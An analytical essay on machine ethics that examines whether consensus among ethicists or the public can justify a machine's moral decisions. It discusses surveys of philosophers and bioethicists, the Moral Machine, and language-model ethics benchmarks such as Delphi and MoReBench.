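If some hospital staff think a robot was wrong to stay with one patient until its battery ran out, the Andersons would ask ethicists whether those staff are right. The website of their project, Machine Ethics, lists consensus as the first of four steps. The team finds cases on which people generally agree, and only then works out the duties and the principle behind them.

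The Andersons believe that ethics has experts. In 2011, in a passage that Hooker and Kim quote, they wrote that expertise "comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters", and that ordinary people probably aren't the best judges of a dilemma. In 2015, they said that ethicists agree in many particular cases about which features matter and what to do. They accepted that some areas may have no consensus, but expected one wherever machines are likely to work, such as assisted driving, eldercare, and search and rescue. They said that machines should not make decisions where ethicists currently have no consensus.

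The Andersons also think we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, they say that evolution has disposed people to favour themselves and their own group, but that someone who asks how a machine should treat people has less to gain from a biased answer. They compare her to a person behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", who chooses principles of justice without knowing her place in society.

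This is plausible for a robot that looks after one person, but less so for a car, since most people know whether they will be riding in it. In 2016, the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan reported that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers.

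The Andersons' position combines three claims: that ethicists agree, that what they agree on is right, and that a machine may therefore act on it when dealing with everyone else. Neither of the first two claims implies the next. Doctors in 1800 largely agreed that bleeding a patient cured fevers, and they were wrong. A neighbour may know how you should spend your savings without being entitled to spend them.

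### How much ethicists agree

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers survey in 2020, and 1,785 philosophers from all branches of the subject took part. On ethical theory they were split three ways. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person, 32% towards deontology and 31% towards consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

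Philosophers agreed more about one of the best-known cases in ethics. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. About 63% said you should switch it and 13% said you shouldn't, while the rest gave other answers or none. About twice as many philosophers would switch the trolley as accept consequentialism, which means that many who reject the theory agree with its verdict. In another version, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Here 56% wouldn't push him and 22% would.

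Those figures cover philosophers in general. For medicine, there is a survey of the people whose agreement the Andersons were relying on. Pierson, Gibert, Orszag and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, contacted 1,713 people who had presented at the main US bioethics conference or belonged to a US training programme, and 824 of them (48%) answered. These are some of the results:

| Is it ethically permissible to... | Bioethicists who said yes |
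|---|---|
| have an abortion? | 87% |
| select embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition? | 82% |
| help patients end their own lives at their request? | 59% |
| select embryos for traits such as eye colour or height? | 22% |
| pay people for organs such as kidneys? | 15% |

In *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (2024), Schonfeld, writing as president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, noted the high levels of agreement and was largely unsurprised by the findings. But agreement was not equally high on every question, which matters for a program that learns from a small panel. The Andersons tested GenEth on five ethicists. If panels of five bioethicists were picked at random and decided by majority, fewer than one in fifty would say abortion was impermissible. On assisted dying, about one in three would give the opposite answer to that of the profession as a whole,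 if everyone who didn't say yes is counted as a no.

Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists' normative commitments predict their views on the issues. This weakens the hope that experts who disagree about theory will still agree about cases, a hope Toulmin drew from his years with the US commission on human research. Such experts sometimes do agree, as they do about the trolley case, but when they don't, a team can change what its machine learns by recruiting more consequentialists.

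People can disagree about small dilemmas as well as about abortion. The Andersons can reply that a care robot won't be deciding about abortions, and in the joint reply they complain that critics assume every ethical dilemma is a matter of life and death, while their eldercare robot spends its time on reminders, offers of help and its battery. But the same reply discusses an elderly person who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, would build the robot to always put wellbeing before pleasure. The Andersons would have it follow the doctor. If the doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking because it might be a sign of depression, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the wine. Erica Neely, a philosopher, thinks a care robot should probably refuse because the patient accepted it to look after his health, but a robot that only fetches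 things should bring the glass. If the patient is dying and the staff only want to keep him comfortable, she thinks the harm to his health might not matter.

These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because each adds facts that the example leaves out. If the three could only have chosen between "bring it" and "don't", they might well have agreed on "don't", and the program would have learned nothing about the dying man.

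Even a religious refusal like the one MedEthEx learned from looks less settled when relatives are involved. The Ethics Dispatch's *Ask a Bioethicist* (July 2026) put a similar case to three bioethicists. A patient has refused treatment on religious grounds, but her husband and adult daughter consent to a life-saving blood transfusion. The editors chose the case to show that reasonable people can weigh the same values differently and reach different conclusions.

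The Andersons also expected consensus on driving. An official test came in 2016, when Germany formed a committee to write guidelines for automated vehicles. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, point out that most of the committee's rules were uncontroversial, such as a ban on distinguishing between people by age or gender. The committee was vague on harder questions. One rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another, then adds that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", so a programmer could cite it both for and against making a car hit one person rather than two.

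In *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015), Tatjana Kochetkova would limit medical machines to "consensus cases", which a professional code already covers. Anyone could then check for consensus by looking it up in the code. But the German guidelines were also a kind of code, and the committee could agree on them partly because they left the difficult choice open.

### Whether agreement shows that a verdict is right

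*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues, against the Andersons, that even when ethicists agree about a case, we can't know that their intuitions are reliable without comparing them with ethical principles that we have established in some other way. If we can establish such principles, we may as well program them and leave the ethicists out.

This isn't decisive, because we can test a judge without knowing the right answers, just as we can find faults in a set of scales by weighing the same bag twice. An ethicist whose verdict changes with the wording of a question, or with what she read just before it, is unreliable whichever verdict is correct. Consistency doesn't prove that an ethicist is right, since she could be wrong in the same way each time.

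In a study published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to judge pairs of hypothetical cases, and varied which case came first. One pair consisted of switching a trolley and pushing a man in front of it. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly than people who read about the switch first. The study found that order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected academics from other fields and people outside universities.

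They then asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming him as a side effect. The order in which philosophers had seen the cases substantially influenced whether they endorsed the principles. This complicates the Andersons' method, because a philosopher who checks a learned principle against her convictions may be relying on convictions that depend on the order in which she read the cases.

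Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, in 2015, added a problem about an epidemic. In the classic version, a disease threatens 600 people, and you can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Other participants read that 400 people will die under the certain option, which is the same outcome. People gamble more often when the question mentions deaths, and the philosophers showed this shift no less than other academics. Making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the issues or had held a stable opinion beforehand.

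In a 2022 study, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists for five known biases. The ethicists showed some of them too, but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. Horvath and Wiegmann didn't think the advantage was large enough to support the usual claim that philosophers' training protects their intuitions.

The experiments used cases that are famous for being difficult. If someone is unsure whether to push the man, it isn't surprising that a small change in presentation affects her answer. It doesn't follow that reading about a bale of hay first would change an ethicist's mind about whether a car should brake for a pedestrian. The Andersons want to train on clear cases, and the experiments suggest an easy way to find them. A team could give the same cases to several ethicists in different orders and wordings, and keep only the cases where the verdict stayed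 the same.

Hooker and Kim use evidence of this type against the Andersons. They say that an intuition isn't an argument, that morally irrelevant cues can alter it, and that professionals' intuitions don't differ significantly from other people's. For the last point, they cite a review by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. They admit in a footnote that the review concerns whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs and doesn't directly study their intuitions. They argue that it is still relevant because people often use intuitions to guide their behaviour.

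That inference is weak, as Schwitzgebel and Rust's own research shows. In their survey, about 60% of ethicists thought eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, yet similar proportions of the two groups reported eating it at their last evening meal. Ethicists' judgements can therefore differ greatly from other people's even when their behaviour is similar. Hooker and Kim would have had better support from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who studied the judgements themselves.

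Hooker and Kim also compare machine ethics to self-driving cars. One reason to build such cars is that human drivers make mistakes, so machine ethics should likewise avoid human intuitions if they are unreliable. But people also have to write the alternative, and they check it against intuitions. For example, it takes an intuition to see that the nurse who wanted a quiet lunch had done nothing wrong.

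How much an agreement proves also depends on how the ethicists reached it. Suppose each of five ethicists is right about a certain kind of yes-or-no case 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all agree, there is a 99% chance that they are right, because five independent mistakes are rare. If they all learned the answer from the same textbook, the chance is still 70%, because their agreement adds no evidence beyond the textbook. If each were right only 30% of the time, independent agreement would make it almost certain that they were wrong. Nobody knows the real percentages in ethics, but the point about independence doesn't depend on them. MedEthEx's answers came partly from one book, and later bioethicists who agree with them may have studied it.

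A better case for moral expertise doesn't rest on intuitions. Vanadia and Shaw (2022), in *Utilitarianism on the front lines*, argue that public health policies contain unstated assumptions, for example about how to value the lives of people who don't exist yet, and that ethicists are best placed to find and criticise them. An ethicist could do the same for a machine, for instance by noticing that MedEthEx's team had counted the same few months of life twice. Anyone could then check her objection without having to trust her. But this kind of expertise makes her most useful as a critic of the training cases, whereas the Andersons' method uses her mainly as the source of the answers.

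### No consensus, no autonomy

Hooker and Kim have two objections to the Andersons' rule that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. The first is that the Andersons also hope machines will make breakthroughs in dilemmas that ethicists can't resolve, which seems impossible if machines must stay out of them. The Andersons can easily answer this, since a program may suggest a principle for a disputed dilemma without being allowed to act on it.

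Their other objection is that a machine may have to choose, and "not making a choice is itself a choice". For example, a care robot that can't decide whether to stop a patient from leaving the building at night lets him leave.

The Andersons answer this in the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, though they were addressing other critics there, who had argued against building moral machines at all. They say that where there is no consensus about what a machine might face in some domain, we shouldn't let it act autonomously there. On this reading, people decide beforehand not to leave the robot in charge of the door, and a nurse is there instead, so the robot is never left there unable to decide.

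That works only if a nurse is available, and the Andersons say that there are too few people to do this work, which they give as a reason for building care robots. It also works only if disputed cases fall in separate domains from the agreed ones, and in driving they don't. Almost everyone agrees that a car should brake for a person whom its driver hasn't seen, but many people disagree about whether it should swerve away from two pedestrians and hit a third. Both situations can arise on the same street in the same minute. If the domain is driving, a single disputed case is enough to rule out every autonomous car, including the braking that almost everyone supports. If the domain is only the disputed case, the car must recognise it and hand over to a person at once.

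A person can't take over a self-driving car that quickly. Ben Byford, a technologist and contributor to the joint reply, cites research suggesting that it is too optimistic to expect passengers to stay alert, and concludes that it may be safer never to return control to them at short notice. He adds that drones and stock-market algorithms raise the same problem. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher, sees three options for self-driving cars: forbid them, build them without any moral sensitivity, or build them with some. He prefers the last. Programming the car to freeze whenever it meets a moral question would not prevent a collision at fifty miles an hour, and would defeat the purpose of having a self-driving car.

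The most promising way to save the rule is to agree on a fallback. Ethicists who can't agree on whether the car should swerve may still agree that, in such cases, it should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, perhaps because they don't want a machine to select victims. Alejandro Rosas, another philosopher in the joint reply, would let the law settle such dilemmas and have the car comply without reasoning about them. Both approaches give the machine an instruction and need consensus only on what to do when people disagree, which may be easier to reach. Hooker and Kim's point still partly applies, because the two people in the lane will die as a result of somebody's choice of fallback, and their families can ask for a better justification than the experts' lack of an opinion.

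The rule also needs a threshold, which the Andersons don't give. In the Ethical Turing Test they treated a majority of five as a consensus. By that standard, the 59% of bioethicists who favour assisted dying form a consensus, but few people would want a robot to act on it. If the threshold were 80%, the 63% of philosophers who favour switching the trolley would fall short, but leaving out those who took neither side would raise the figure to 83%, which would pass.

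### Asking the public

Bioethicists might have no right to decide for other people even when 87% of them agree. That is the share who support abortion, which is higher than among the US public. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists are also less likely than the public to approve of paying organ donors, and that their field is less diverse than both the country and other academic disciplines. Pierson told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that a homogeneous field lacks the range of experience it needs, which undermines its legitimacy. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* warns that simply deferring to supposed experts can entrench their prejudices, but also rejects the idea that the most popular answer is always the best justified.

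*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) discusses the American journalist Walter Lippmann's classic argument for leaving policy to experts. Lippmann thought that public opinion doesn't reason or investigate, and that nobody has time to be well informed about every question. Even a medical expert, for instance, is a layman on interest rates. *Society-in-the-Loop* accepts much of this but adds that the public also shapes a society's values. For example, experts can tell people that exercise is good for their health, but they can't dictate how much people should care about it.

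The Moral Machine was the largest attempt to find out what the public wants from machines. The website showed visitors two possible crashes of a self-driving car and asked which they would choose. In 2018, Edmond Awad, Rahwan and their colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

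These figures total the choices visitors made when they had only a few facts about strangers and nothing at stake. Most visitors were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, so the totals don't represent the opinion of any country. The German committee banned distinctions by age, and according to Kusterbeck, bioethicists also tend to favour giving lives equal consideration at any age, while the public prefers to save younger patients. Even a perfect sample of the public would only make us surer that it disagrees with the experts, and wouldn't show whether older people's lives should count for less.

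Ritesh Noothigattu and his colleagues used answers from 1.3 million of these visitors to build a voting system, also published in 2018. They proposed it for dilemmas with no agreed ethical standard to program. The system gives each voter a weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of people saved and whether they were crossing legally, and predicts the voter's choices from the weighted sum plus random noise. It then averages the weights of all voters, and in a new dilemma the car picks the outcome with the highest average score. The voters don't need to have seen that dilemma, and the car can do the calculation in time to act.

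An average of weights can differ from a vote, however. Suppose a car can save either two people who are crossing illegally or one who is crossing legally, and three voters have these weights:

| | One extra life | Crossing legally | Would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | the two people |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | the two people |
| Cara | 0 | 6 | the one person |
| Average | 1.3 | 2.7 | the one person |

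Two of the three voters would save the two people, but the system saves the one. The noise is the same size for everyone, so a high weight means only that a voter's answers are easy to predict. It doesn't show that Cara cared more about the law than the others cared about the extra life, which might have made the result seem fair. She may have clicked on the legal pedestrian every time because she was in a hurry. In practice, with over a million voters, such oddities will often cancel out. As with any vote, people can still object that a minority, such as cyclists, could always lose because there are more drivers.

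The Andersons later joined this line of work. With Awad and the logician Beishui Liao, they proposed that experts should choose the conflicting features, the public should judge scenarios built from them, and a program like GenEth should turn the verdicts into a principle. They want a rule that a machine can follow and a policy that people can read, which a table of averaged weights doesn't provide. They would ask the public because views on life and death are emotional, which makes it hard for people to accept an authority's instructions, and because it isn't always clear which view is correct.

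They tried the method on sixteen Moral Machine scenarios, first with verdicts from a policy they had made up, "Spare legal adults and most children". From these the program learned that one crash is preferable to another if it meets any of three conditions:

1. It is at least 2 better on sparing males, no more than 2 worse on sparing people who obey the law, and no worse on sparing the young.
2. It is no more than 3 worse on sparing females, no more than 2 worse on sparing people who obey the law, and no worse on sparing the young.
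3. It is no more than 3 worse on sparing females and at least 1 better on sparing the young.

The principle refers to gender, although the policy didn't. Suppose the car can either run into two men or swerve into an empty lane. Running into them scores 4 worse on sparing males, because the car kills two it could have spared. The second condition sets no limit on males, so it makes running into them preferable. The first condition makes swerving preferable, so the two options tie. If the pedestrians are two women, running into them scores 4 worse on sparing females and meets none of the conditions, so the car must swerve. It would be strange to present this principle to the public as the policy it had chosen, because, as Awad and colleagues explain, the principle is only the least specific set of conditions that fits the sixteen cases, not a summary of the policy.

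For the real verdicts, Awad and colleagues used about 15,500 answers from roughly 1,200 visitors, and said that a nationally representative sample would be better. The program needs one preferable action for each scenario, so a scenario that split people 51 to 49 has the same influence as one on which nearly everyone agreed. With GenEth, an ethicist would at least have been expected to confirm the duties. Awad and colleagues keep some of that control, because experts would have to approve any scenario that sets males against females. The experts therefore decide what the public may vote on, and the vote can't justify that decision.

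Awad and colleagues strongly recommend consulting ethicists and lawyers, but suggest that citizens' preferences could break the tie when experts can't reach a consensus. This is hard to combine with the Andersons' rule of 2015 and 2019 that a machine shouldn't decide when ethicists disagree, since the public may now decide and the machine carry out the result. The two can be reconciled if the vote isn't evidence about which action is right. A town evenly split between building a bridge and a library can reasonably vote, and the losers can accept the result without changing their minds. The machine would then have an answer that is fair to the voters, but its makers could no longer say that it had learned what is ethically correct.

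Some bioethicists would instead use public preferences as one input to a process like Rawls's reflective equilibrium. They would keep a preference if it fit defensible ethical principles, so they might keep the wish to save more lives but would reject a wish to save people of higher status. This protects minorities better than a vote does, but the people who choose the principles will mostly be ethicists.

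Authority over other people has to come from somewhere else. In a care home, it can come partly from the patient. Neely's argument for refusing the fourth glass of wine depends on the patient having agreed to a robot that would look after his health, and he could withdraw that agreement. Pedestrians have made no such agreement about autonomous cars, but a legislature can set rules for those cars. In 2021, the German parliament passed a law on autonomous driving that requires cars not to weigh people's lives by personal characteristics, much as the committee had advised. The law binds German manufacturers even though millions of visitors to the Moral Machine had preferred to save the young, and voters who dislike it can elect a parliament to repeal it.

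## Duties, rules and cases in language models, 2021 to 2026

Someone also has to describe each situation in a form a program can use, whether the verdicts come from ethicists, voters or a parliament. McLaren and Ashley encoded Truth-Teller's dilemmas by hand, SIROCCO's users had to write theirs in a formal language, and ethicists using GenEth have to name the relevant features and grade them. A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can start from a nurse's notes. For example, the notes might record that a patient refused surgery after two nights without sleep, because a cousin who had the same operation ended up in a wheelchair. The model can list the considerations: she may be exhausted, she may be wrong about the risk, and she is entitled to refuse.

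The model may not weigh these considerations well or consistently, however. If it recommends going back to talk to her, that one recommendation doesn't show how serious her mistake has to be to justify another conversation, or whether the answer would change if the notes mentioned the cousin before the lost sleep.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi to answer moral questions. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, whereas MedEthEx had learned from four cases. Crowd workers, who are paid to do short tasks online, had made the judgements for existing datasets, and Jiang and colleagues used them unchanged. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a judgement's label could be 1 for good, −1 for bad, or 0 for neutral or discretionary.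 These labels don't record which duty led to the judgement.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, examines what a program can learn this way. Training presumably maximised the sum of log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the examples, where *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability the model assigns to a worker's judgement *j* about a situation *s*. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the results of polling the same workers. If seven in ten of them thought a nurse should leave a refusing patient alone, the model would learn that proportion, but not whether the seven were right. Ross also took people's convictions as data, but he asked the theorist to compare them and reject those that didn't survive reflection, a step Delphi's makers skipped.

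Agreement with people also reveals little about a model's principles. Suppose a model rates running over four people to save one as worse than running over one to save four. A utilitarian and a deontologist would probably both accept that ranking, but the deontologist thinks both acts are wrong, while the utilitarian thinks the second is acceptable. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* therefore examines which moral theory Delphi's answers fit best rather than how often they match people's.

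Zhu and Lazar (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that later models developed a certain degree of moral reasoning without specialized moral training. General training on internet text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback, was enough. Researchers then began to compare these general-purpose models with people.

### Rated above an ethicist

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate short moral evaluations without telling them who had written each one. Undergraduates had written half and the language model GPT-4 had written the other half, and the raters preferred GPT-4's.

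In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice by Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but there was no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes the preprint's claim that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", and reports a warning from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to take research of this kind with a grain of salt.

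The raters were members of the public, recruited online. People write to Appiah's column because they find their dilemmas hard, so the raters probably could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. They may also have been judging the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a peer-reviewed reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings to style. Unlike the test of Truth-Teller, in which ethicists graded the program, this study had the public grade the ethicist, so it measured how persuasive he is.

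The ratings bear on Susan Anderson's argument that people won't accept a machine as ethical unless it can defend what it did. People seem quite ready to accept a language model's reasons. But Anderson wanted the machine to cite the principle from which it had calculated its behaviour, and raters can't tell from a well-written paragraph whether the stated reasons produced the advice.

### Criteria instead of verdicts

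For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, to set the standard for answers to 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act by itself. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and another reviewed them, which produced 23,018 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important). For the patient who refuses surgery, a criterion with weight 3 might be that the answer considers whether she understands the risk, and one with weight −3 that it recommends deceiving her. A separate language model then checks each answer against each criterion.

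This requires less agreement than GenEth does, because the experts don't have to agree on what the patient's nurse should do. Bioethicists who are divided over assisted dying could presumably still agree that an answer should consider whether the patient is in pain. Chiu and colleagues used 30 of the dilemmas to test whether an answer's conclusion affected its score. One group of experts wrote high-quality answers that argued for one conclusion, and a second group argued for the opposite. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

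Fourteen models from 2025 satisfied these shares of the criteria:

| Type of criterion | What it asks for | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless outcome | no harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Clear process | systematic, well-supported reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying | all the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helpful outcome | practical guidance on the options | 50.1% |
| Logical process | a justified account of how the considerations interact | 47.9% |

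The text of *MoReBench* gives lower averages, such as 41.5% for logical process, but the figures for the fourteen models average 47.9%. The criteria closest to weighing have the lowest average, by a small margin. The models' scores ranged from 26.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for the largest Qwen3 model.

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether models could reason within a particular theory. The models scored about 65% on both Kant's ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism, and lower on Aristotle's virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement between people. Ross's theory wasn't among the five, so the results don't show how well models can reason from prima facie duties when asked to.

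### Did the experts ask too much?

Zhu and Lazar think these scores make the models look worse than they are. They gave several models the experts' task of writing criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The lists by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. The models could therefore name many considerations that they had left out of their answers.

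Much weaker models did almost as well. LLaMA 3.2 3B's lists covered 81.2% of the experts' points, though its answers scored only 54.4%. This supports Zhu and Lazar's claim that models can find what matters, but it also suggests that doing so is easier than answering well. The comparison only checks whether the experts' points appear in a model's list, so it doesn't penalize irrelevant ones.

Zhu and Lazar examined the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. Even there, they counted 5,748 points that only the models made, across eleven models, and 2,542 that only the experts made. Most of the models' surplus concerns how to present an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of a role, the totals are 1,448 for the models and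 1,330 for the experts. Among these points, the experts raised a general duty or right more often (101 times against 31). Zhu and Lazar accept that some of what the models added may not count as moral considerations.

Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite any that were too narrow for most good answers to meet. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models altered 44% of the criteria, and the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the experts' wording explains much of the original shortfall.

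That may be right, since the experts' instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. But they also called for criteria specific to the dilemma, and removing detail makes almost any test easier. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either the small model reasons about morality almost as well as the large one, or the new criteria are too easy to separate them. GPT-5.4 was also among the models whose scores rose.

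Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is above or below human level. The experts' answers to the 30 dilemmas come close to providing that comparison. If the experts' scores of 0.53 and 0.55 are on the same scale as the models' original 63 to 75, the models scored higher. However, the published formula counts an unmet criterion as −1 instead of 0. Under that formula, a score of 0.53 means meeting about 77% of the criteria by weight, which would put the experts slightly ahead of the best model if the models' scores are plain percentages.

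These figures don't show whether a model's judgement is stable. Zhu and Lazar cite research by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Philosophers' judgements also shift with the order and wording of cases, so instability alone doesn't make models worse than ethicists. But a model can give the same advice to millions of people, who have no ethicist to ask for a second opinion.

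### Values in writing

Developers also tell their models in writing what to value. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes how this works in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The developer writes a list of principles, and a model judges sample outputs by them. Training on these judgements makes the final model more likely to produce outputs that follow the principles. The older method uses people's judgements instead, and because it has no written list, it is harder to say afterwards what the model has learned.

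Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution it published for Claude in 2023, drawing on outside sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. Two groups of participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and the resulting public constitution adopted the majority's view. Anthropic kept using its own constitution for Claude, at least at the time. OpenAI paid for similar experiments, but Caputo reports that neither company had fully built the results into its models.

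An instruction never to give anyone a recipe for anthrax is a fixed rule, much like the prohibitions in Arkin's governor. An instruction to be fair leaves the model to decide what counts as fair. Researchers at Anthropic tested an extremely general instruction, a constitution whose only principle was roughly to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmful outputs than one trained on human feedback, though more specific principles gave the researchers finer control. They also saw a danger in letting the model decide what "good for humanity" means. The model takes the meaning from its training text, so the meaning will vary with culture, language and period.

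A model given several principles also needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. Caputo proposes adding higher principles that take priority over the rest, including protection for minorities, but says it isn't clear how to build them into a model. A constitution with no way to weigh its principles has the gap that Rawls found in theories like Ross's. A model trained on it still answers every question, because training leaves the weighing to the model, but someone reading the constitution can't see how the model does it.

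### Varying a case

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the University of Washington thought that examples could clarify what general principles leave vague. *Case Repositories* began with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells the data of its millions of users asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

Twenty legal experts discussed the questions in six online workshops. They considered five kinds of reply, from a warning that the question may break the rules to a detailed answer with facts, and explained what would affect their choice. For the game company, their choice depended on whether children played the games, where the company operated and what data its advertisers collected. GPT-4 then wrote versions of the question that each changed one of these details. In one, the advertisers collect no data, in another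 they collect it but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. The last step is for members of the public to rate each reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate and how harmful it is.

Awad and colleagues had proposed the same division of labour between experts and the public for self-driving cars. The supply of variations is new. It could help determine how long a patient must have held a religious belief for a refusal based on it to count as fully autonomous, a question MedEthEx left open. A hospital could generate versions of such a refusal in which the patient converted last week, last year or ten years ago, and see where people's judgements change. Each set varies only one thing, so the hospital would need further versions to test whether severe pain moves that point.

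Feng and colleagues meant the repository to guide a model's answers to new questions. When Caputo wrote his article, nobody had used this approach to train a model.

### Binding precedents

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a simpler use of cases. Their program finds the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then decides whether each one is a proper precedent. The most common decision among the chosen precedents becomes the decision in the new case, and the closest precedent breaks a tie.

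They tried this on two tasks. One was to decide whether moderators of a Reddit discussion group should keep or remove a comment, and the other was to rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5. In the comparison condition, people or the model worked from written guidelines. Precedents gave more accurate decisions in four of the five groups tested, with gains of 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people chose the precedents and 20.8 to 32.9 points when GPT-4 Turbo did. Some of the human samples were tiny. The 23.3-point gain, for a group about the coronavirus, came from a single batch of ten comments.

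"Accurate" here means matching the moderators' past decisions, or the average rating by people of a similar background. No ethicist was involved, and moderators who always removed polite criticism would have counted as right every time. The results show that past decisions can convey a community's standards better than its written rules do, which is useful if those standards are worth following.

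Chen and Zhang also let people read the precedents and then decide freely. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on the guidelines. The fifth group was r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. There, free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points, while binding precedents made no significant difference. Binding precedents did help this group when there were more cases and the language model did the choosing. Chen and Zhang suggest that the subreddit's comments are longer and more complicated, so a relevant precedent can still have the wrong outcome for the new case.

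Chen and Zhang's cases record only the outcome. A person who thinks that a precedent is relevant but that one new fact calls for a different decision can leave the precedent out, but can't record that fact as a reason for later cases. A court in Horty's model could distinguish the precedent, because each decision records the reasons behind it.

### SIROCCO's successor

ProEthica, presented in Rauch's (2025) *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, keeps more of the reasoning and is meant to help professionals make decisions consistent with their codes and precedents. It builds on McLaren's idea that past decisions define a principle, and uses cases from the same engineering ethics board as SIROCCO. But its users don't need a formal language, because a language model reads the ordinary text of a case and extracts nine kinds of item, such as roles, principles, obligations,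 actions and constraints. Fixed definitions limit what can count as each.

Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, work through one of the board's cases, about an engineer who uses AI in design work. The model extracts more than 130 items, including the state of lacking competence in AI and the obligation to verify AI-generated designs. ProEthica then identifies conflicts among the principles and obligations, in this case between efficiency and competence, and between delivering on time and checking the work. It also lists five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist, and links the case to 23 similar precedents. A user reviews each stage and can correct it. In this example, the user changed five definitions and one causal link.

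The text of a decided case includes the board's analysis and conclusions, so the example doesn't show whether ProEthica could have found the conflicts from the facts alone, as it would have to with a new case. Rauch reports that in early tests ProEthica retrieved relevant precedents and did better than a language model alone, but gives no figures. A test like McLaren's of SIROCCO, comparing ProEthica with a version that lacks the nine kinds of item, would show whether those items improve its results.

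### Rules that need cases

Caputo argues that neither written principles nor cases are enough alone. He uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park. Judges learn what counts as a vehicle from examples, and no extra wording would cover every possible machine. But an example doesn't help until someone says which of its features matter, which is also the critics' objection to casuistry.

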